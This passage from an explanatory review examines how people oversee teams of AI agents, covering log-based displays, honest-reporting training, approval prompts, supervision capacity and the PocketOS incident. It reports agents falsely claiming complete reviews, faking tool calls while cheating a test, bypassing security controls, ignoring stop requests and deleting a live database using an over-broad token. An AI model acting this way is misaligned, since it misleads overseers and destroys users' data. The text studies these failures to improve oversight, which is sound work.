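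Errors can accumulate across subagents. Suppose each of four subagents has a 10% chance of sending the orchestrator a false claim. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If the orchestrator catches a quarter of the false claims, each subagent has a 7.5% chance of getting one through, and the chance that at least one reaches the user is 1 − 0.925⁴, or about 27%. The input figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the subagents' errors are independent. If all four subagents misread pricing pages in the same way, fewer jobs would contain errors, but each of those jobs would contain several.

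The trace that a summary is based on can also be wrong. In the failed pizza order, the trace listed three items when the cart held two, so a diagram or checklist that accurately reproduced it would have repeated the mistake. The cart was visible in the browser. For orders, payments and bookings, a display should therefore show the cart, receipt or confirmation page beside the agent's description of it.

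### Computing the view from the log

Software can fill in part of a display directly from the log, without an AI model's interpretation. Trace2Flow matches tool calls to boxes this way, and Smyth and colleagues use the same approach to list the files an agent opened. For the vendor comparison, software could print "opened 3 of 4 pricing pages" above the memo. Such a line would have exposed the gap in every misleading OverclaimBench report, since the researchers found the gaps the same way.

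But an agent can open a file without reading all of it. Among the runs that opened every file, 18% read less than half of the lines. A better display would show both figures, such as "opened 240 of 240 files, read 57% of the text" for one of GPT-5.6-sol's proof reviews. That review still found all three defects, so a low figure doesn't prove that a review failed, but it is a reason to look more closely.

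Agents can also read a mistake without noticing it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step and asked whether it was ready for approval. In some runs, the model approved the proof and restated the faulty step correctly, as if that were what the file said. Software would still have accurately recorded that the agent read the whole proof.

The log also needs protection from the agents. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls, and the agents had expected someone to inspect their records. Ordinary office agents have much less reason to fake tool calls, but a view computed from a log is only reliable if the agents can't write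 to it.

### Linking claims to evidence

Counting opened pages can't show whether a price is current or covers 50 users. For claims like these, the report can point to the supporting evidence. Displays that link claims to actions already do some of this, but Yang and colleagues want reports to be more precise about what the evidence establishes. Under their proposal, a report would say which version each important claim applies to, how and in what setting the agent tested it, where the evidence is, and what nobody has confirmed yet.

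In one of their cases, an agent tested a plugin, an add-on for another program, using a stand-in for that program. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it would start normally. When the user tried it, it hung. A faithful report would have said that the plugin started with the stand-in and that nobody had yet tried it in the real program. In the vendor memo, the equivalent would be "$40 per user, from a page archived in March; current price not confirmed", which would let the manager see what is missing without any technical knowledge.

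Real evidence can be attached to the wrong claim. In another case, an agent reported that its fix was running and the service was healthy, but the health check was of an older version without the fix. A link to that check would have looked convincing. The simplified view should therefore show the date and version beside the link, so that the user doesn't have to open it to find them.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest a similar remedy for reports that describe the plan. The display would show which planned steps have a matching action in the log and which actions the agent never planned. The manager would see that no agent opened the current contract, even though the plan included that step. She should ask about this rather than assume it was an error, since agents often have good reasons to change their plans. Neither team has tested its proposal with users.

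### Training agents to report honestly

The most direct remedy would be agents that describe their work truthfully. Smyth and colleagues think current training may encourage false descriptions instead. If a grader sees only the final report, an agent that admits to an incomplete review may score lower than one that claims to have read everything. They haven't tested this explanation, but OpenAI has attributed similar false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

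OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. In OverclaimBench, 93.6% of incomplete reviews by the GPT-5.6 models, which came out after that change, were still misleading. The training may still have had some effect. The models might have been worse without it, and they may have learned to admit that a task is impossible without learning to admit that they skipped part of a possible one.

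Results for Anthropic's Fable 5 show a similar gap between tests. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a commercial guide to Anthropic's system card for the two models, Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of code in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Yet in OverclaimBench's main test, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of 100 runs. A low rate of dishonesty on one test is evidently a poor guide to how honestly a model will report on a long review.

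Newer models may report their work more accurately. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less likely than its earlier models to claim falsely that it has completed a task. But the company ran that assessment itself, and OverclaimBench doesn't cover Mythos 5.1 or GPT-6, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would appear in long reviews or in teams of agents.

An agent rewarded only for avoiding false claims could learn to claim so little that its reports become useless. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest testing graders with three reports on the same work: one that overstates the result, one that is accurate and one that hedges too much. All three should get the same score for the work, but the accurate one should get the highest score for reporting. They also warn that agents trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it.

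## Whether people can intervene in time

A purchasing manager whose display accurately shows the agents' work might notice that one vendor's price came from an archived page. She can have the agents look up the current price if they are still writing the memo, but she is too late if one has already accepted the vendor's terms. Agent products offer up to four ways to intervene: editing the plan before work starts, approving or refusing individual actions, pausing the agents or taking over from them, and rerunning the work from an earlier point.

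### What users want to stop

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for complaints about agents. They counted failures in how an agent handled a job, such as exceeding its instructions, and left out cases where the task was too hard for it. They defined 23 types of failure in seven groups, and an AI model found 6,623 examples in 4,367 of the posts.

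| Group | Share | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | Runs on without progress (15.4%), uses far more than the task warrants (9.1%), stops too early (4.5%) |
| Adherence | 26.8% | Ignores an instruction (13.0%), departs from the agreed plan (11.5%), plans unwanted work (1.8%), keeps to a plan that events have overtaken (0.5%) |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Misreports its actions (10.3%), the state of files or systems (3.2%), its tools (3.1%), or what a source contains (0.8%) |
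| Limits of autonomy | 15.7% | Works outside the task (7.5%), takes a consequential step without asking (4.2%), bypasses a security control (1.3%), asks needlessly (1.2%), exceeds its role (0.8%), creates needless subagents or gives them too much power (0.6%) |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Sounds too certain (3.6%), gives in to the user against the evidence (1.4%), flatters or apologises too much (1.3%), overrates its own work (0.5%) |
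| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Reveals data to people or tools that shouldn't have it |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Passes the check but misses the point of the task |

The shares reflect what people post about, mostly in communities for programmers and AI enthusiasts. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users of agents, nearly half of them software engineers. The number of these users who had experienced a given failure was unrelated to how often that failure came up on Reddit.

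The survey also found that people considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice. Of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery, which anyone can see in an agent's reply, 13 had experienced it. Only five of 17 had known an agent to bypass a security control. Such bypasses may be rarer, but some people may also have missed them. People who had experienced a failure rated it easier to notice than people who only thought it plausible did, so newcomers to agents are probably the least able to step in.

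### Editing the plan

A plan takes little work to correct because the agents haven't done anything yet. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues note in *AgentGUI* (2026) that Magentic-UI, the system from the aquarium studies, lets users plan with the agent and then share the work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite findings that Magentic-UI and two similar systems perform better with a person's help than fully autonomous agents do.

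*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents AMBIPOM, a prototype for editing the plans of agent teams. Users can change a plan's wording or structure. The purchasing manager could type "include support costs", or add a step for support costs herself. She could edit the whole plan or one part of it, and change the general approach or a small detail. In a user study, people combined these kinds of edits and had to balance effort against control and risk. For instance, typing an instruction is easier, but the AI model that revises the plan may also alter steps she was happy with.

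*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether this kind of involvement helps. The study analysed the work of 248 people, most with some experience of language models, who each did six everyday tasks online with a single simulated agent. The tasks included setting alarms, booking flights and paying off a credit card. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and some could do neither.

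| Correct results | Agent acts alone | User approves or corrects each action |
|---|---|---|
| User can't edit the plan | 54% | 53% |
| User can edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

Letting people edit the agent's plan or correct its actions did not reliably improve the results, and both made the work more demanding. In one task, the agent had to make two currency transactions. Its plan put both into one step, but it could carry out only one action per step, so it never completed the task without edits to the plan. Participants who could edit the plan had a button for splitting steps, and a tutorial had explained the rule, but only 10% of them got the right result, or 13% if they could also correct actions.

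Three of the six plans were already perfect, and editing made them worse on average. In the alarm task, 95% of results were correct when the agent worked alone and 75% when people could edit only the plan. People also struggled to tell good plans from bad ones. For the three flawed plans, between 3% and 27% of each group judged correctly whether to trust the plan.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5, and current models write much better plans, so users now have fewer mistakes to fix and are more likely to make a good plan worse by editing it. But the tasks came with fixed instructions, so the experiment couldn't show the main benefit of editing for the purchasing manager, which is that she can add something she forgot to ask for.

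### Approving single actions

Products differ in how often they ask for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes some that ask before every action, some that ask once about the whole plan, and some that ask only when an agent wants to leave a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can work freely. A few let the user change an action before approving it. The system for scientists in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) has three settings. With "assist", the agent only proposes changes. With "approve", it works freely in the user's project folders but asks before it writes elsewhere or submits a job, and with "autopilot", it doesn't ask.

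The best evidence on untrained overseers comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Its 113 participants were US residents who worked outside the software industry. They supervised one simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's requests and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Every prompt described the action in plain language.

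One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model let some actions through and passed the rest, including all seven that went too far, to the user. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | AI model filters first | Set rules first |
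|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Even the people who saw every action let 40% of the excessive ones through. About a third of these people allowed the assistant to read private messages. Some approvals were reasonable. For example, Yan counted a call to the airport to confirm a flight as excessive, but most people would welcome one. Nothing real was at stake, so people may have been more relaxed than they would be with their own accounts.

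The rules gave less protection because people rarely used them to decide anything. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that these rules sent back to them. Yan added participants to the group that used rules after random assignment ended, which makes the comparison less reliable. All three groups reported feeling in control, so an employer couldn't have identified the weakest design by asking users whether they felt in control.

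Professional tools show a similar pattern. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. A careful person would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were harmless, so this rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic also ran a more informative test, which included dangerous commands among the prompts. According to the website Hyrax, testers blocked these commands in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%), while an AI classifier blocked 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it used these results to justify asking users less often, but the decline during a session fits what it calls approval fatigue.

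Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its single actions. People probably read a plan more carefully because it arrives once and describes all the work. They may also reject a plan because they have thought of a better one.

Many approval prompts are hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched to automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not its effect. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in the file. A purchasing manager could judge "accept vendor C's terms for 12 months" far better than the command that carries it out.

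Asking people only about actions that are hard to undo would help. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that only 0.3% of the actions in their coding sessions matched patterns for irreversible commands, or about one action for every five sessions. People could give proper attention to that few prompts. But the patterns covered only a few known commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. They wouldn't catch an email, a payment or an unfamiliar way of deleting data.

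Agents that ask too little may annoy people more than agents that ask too much. The Reddit posts contained 276 complaints about agents that took a consequential step without asking and 81 about agents that asked needlessly.

### Pausing and taking over

A person who watches an agent work can stop it, redirect it or do a step by hand. OpenAI's Operator, for example, let users take control of the browser. None of this requires programming, but the person has to notice the problem in time.

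Agents often work too fast for people to intervene in time. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes eight participants who switched between a browser agent's written plan and its live screen, and often missed actions because the screen changed quickly. When agents are slow, people may stop watching. One of 12 regular AI users interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues reported scrolling through YouTube while the coding agent Codex worked in the background.

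*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of dividing work between a person and an agent that operates a computer, with 48 participants using live websites. The strategy had a clearer effect on how often people were exposed to problematic actions than on whether they could correct them once they were visible. Plan-based strategies led to fewer problematic actions, but they didn't improve people's ability to stop the remaining ones to the same degree. Whether people stepped in also depended on whether they could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgement.

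This is a good reason to put effort into the plan. The findings don't contradict those of He and colleagues, who measured whether the final result was correct, because a plan can keep an agent away from risky steps without improving its answer.

AgentGUI, a tool built by Zhao and colleagues, shows each agent at its own desk in a pixel-art office. A user can interrupt an agent with a message, rewrite its task or hand the work to a different model. The tool is meant for researchers and developers, although typing a message takes no special skill. Eight people used it to answer questions about finished runs. They answered in an average of 90 seconds and got 93% right, compared with 145 seconds and 80% using another dashboard. The study didn't test whether they could steer an agent while it was working.

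AgentGUI also has an AI checker that inspects an agent's work when the agent goes idle and sends the agent back to work if something is missing. In a test where agents had to produce 15 files, one check raised the completion rate of one small model from 44% to 78%. This rate measured only whether the files existed, so their contents could still have been wrong.

A request to stop works only if something enforces it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop. A stop button should therefore cut off the agent's access to its tools and, in a team, every subagent's access too. Otherwise the manager might stop the orchestrator while a subagent continues filling in a vendor's order form.

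### Going back and running the work again

The fourth control is for errors that someone discovers later. AGDebugger, the rewinding tool that Epperson and colleagues built for Magentic-One and similar teams, lets a user return to an earlier message, edit it and have the agents continue from there. If the orchestrator asked a subagent for "the price", the user could change this to "the price for 50 users" without repeating the other research.

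In a test of AGDebugger with 14 people, even the experienced users who tried to correct a run mostly did not reach the right answer. To use the tool well, a person has to find the message that caused the error and know what the agent that receives it can do.

| Control | Technical skill needed | What else the person must know |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the plan's wording | None | What the task requires |
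| Edit the plan's structure | Some, but no programming | How the agents turn steps into actions |
| Approve an action | None if the prompt describes the effect; programming if it shows a command | Whether the task needs the action |
| Pause or take over | None | When to stop, and how to do the step by hand |
| Edit an earlier message and rerun | A good understanding of how the agents work together | Which message caused the error |

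An untrained overseer could get much of the same benefit from a display that listed the agents' assumptions, such as "priced for ten users", and let her correct one and have the agents redo the work.

### How experienced developers oversee agents

Developers have more training than most overseers, yet they make little use of live controls. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports on interviews held in July and August 2025 with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. The developers set limits and standing instructions before the work, drafted plans with the agent, occasionally watched it run and reviewed the result afterwards. They talked most about the review. Most never deliberately looked at an agent's reasoning while it worked, and those who did only glanced at it.

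They could do this because they split large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately. They relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an agent taking unusually long, instead of watching closely. They also found it inefficient to correct an agent halfway through. One developer said that an agent given the right context "doesn't get back on track", so the developer stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started again.

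Reviewing afterwards has its own drawbacks. Whenever an agent fixed one problem, developers felt they had to reread all of its code, because it might have changed something else. How carefully they read depended on the stakes. One developer approved every line of serious software, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype.

As they gain experience, users of Claude Code also seem to move from approving each action to stepping in when necessary. According to the news site The Decoder, an Anthropic study found that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. That share rises to over 40% after 750 sessions, while the interruption rate rises from 5% to about 9%, according to a summary of the study on the website jc-aiwiki.

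The purchasing manager can copy part of this approach by asking for the list of prices first and checking it before she asks for the comparison. But most office work has no ready equivalent to the developers' tests, and she can't read what the agents did if the result looks odd.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Researchers who study robots use a formula called fan-out to estimate how many of them one person can supervise. Applied to agents, it is:

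agents per person = (unattended time + attention time) ÷ attention time

Unattended time is how long an agent can work before it needs the person again, and attention time is how long the person then spends on it. People took roughly six to nine minutes to judge a finished run in one of the Microsoft studies, which gives these results:

| Agent works alone for | Six-minute review | Nine-minute review |
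|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 1.5 agents | 1.3 agents |
| 30 minutes | 6 agents | 4.3 agents |
| 2 hours | 21 agents | 14.3 agents |

With 30-minute jobs, the manager could keep four to six agents busy, but she would have no time for anything else. If each review takes six minutes, a job and its review take 36 minutes, and reviewing six agents' work fills all of that time. With 30 jobs a week, the reviews would take three to four and a half hours.

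The figures for two-hour jobs are probably too high, because longer jobs usually take longer to review. If every five minutes of an agent's work needed one minute of review, the formula would give six agents for jobs of any length. The figures also assume one review per job. If each subagent in a team can interrupt the supervisor with questions, she has to count the subagents separately.

The formula doesn't account for how well the person pays attention. Yan's participants who reviewed every action spent about eight seconds on each. According to the formula, they could supervise 16 agents if each agent asked for approval every two minutes, even though they let through 40% of the excessive actions. Someone who approved every request in one second could supervise 121.

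It also leaves out the time people need to remember what each agent was doing, the waiting when several agents finish at once, and the effects of tiredness. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more decisions to a tired reviewer can make a system less safe, and that an attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with requests.

Unattended time is harder to estimate for agents than for robots. A supervisor can often see that a robot has stopped or left its route, but an agent that has made a silent error looks as if it is working normally, so nobody knows how long it can safely go without attention. The formula also doesn't account for actions during that time that the person can't put right afterwards.

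### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation software for car rental businesses. The company's founder, Jeremy Crane, said the deletion took 9 seconds, according to the AI Incident Database.

The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume that held the live data at Railway, the company's cloud provider. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports Crane's explanation that Railway let a single call delete a volume without confirmation, and that the backups were on the same volume. The agent also had an access token, a kind of password for software, with much broader powers than the task required.

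Lack of training doesn't explain what happened. Aquino's *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (IBM, 2026) reports that Crane is an experienced developer who had given the agent explicit safety rules. He was at his computer at the time, and began to realise what had happened when he got messages that systems were going down. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). VPN Central's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds* reports that Railway later said it had recovered the data and fixed the weakness.

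Editing the plan would probably not have prevented the deletion, because the agent chose it only after running into the problem. A pause button would have been little use either. The deletion took nine seconds, about as long as Yan's participants took to decide on one action, and Crane would first have had to notice that something was wrong. Rerunning the task from an earlier message wouldn't have restored the data.

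A confirmation prompt might have worked if it had made clear that the volume held live customer data and its backups. But Crane would still have had to read it carefully, perhaps after dozens of harmless prompts. A token without permission to delete volumes would have stopped the agent even with nobody watching, and separate backups would have made the mistake much easier to repair.
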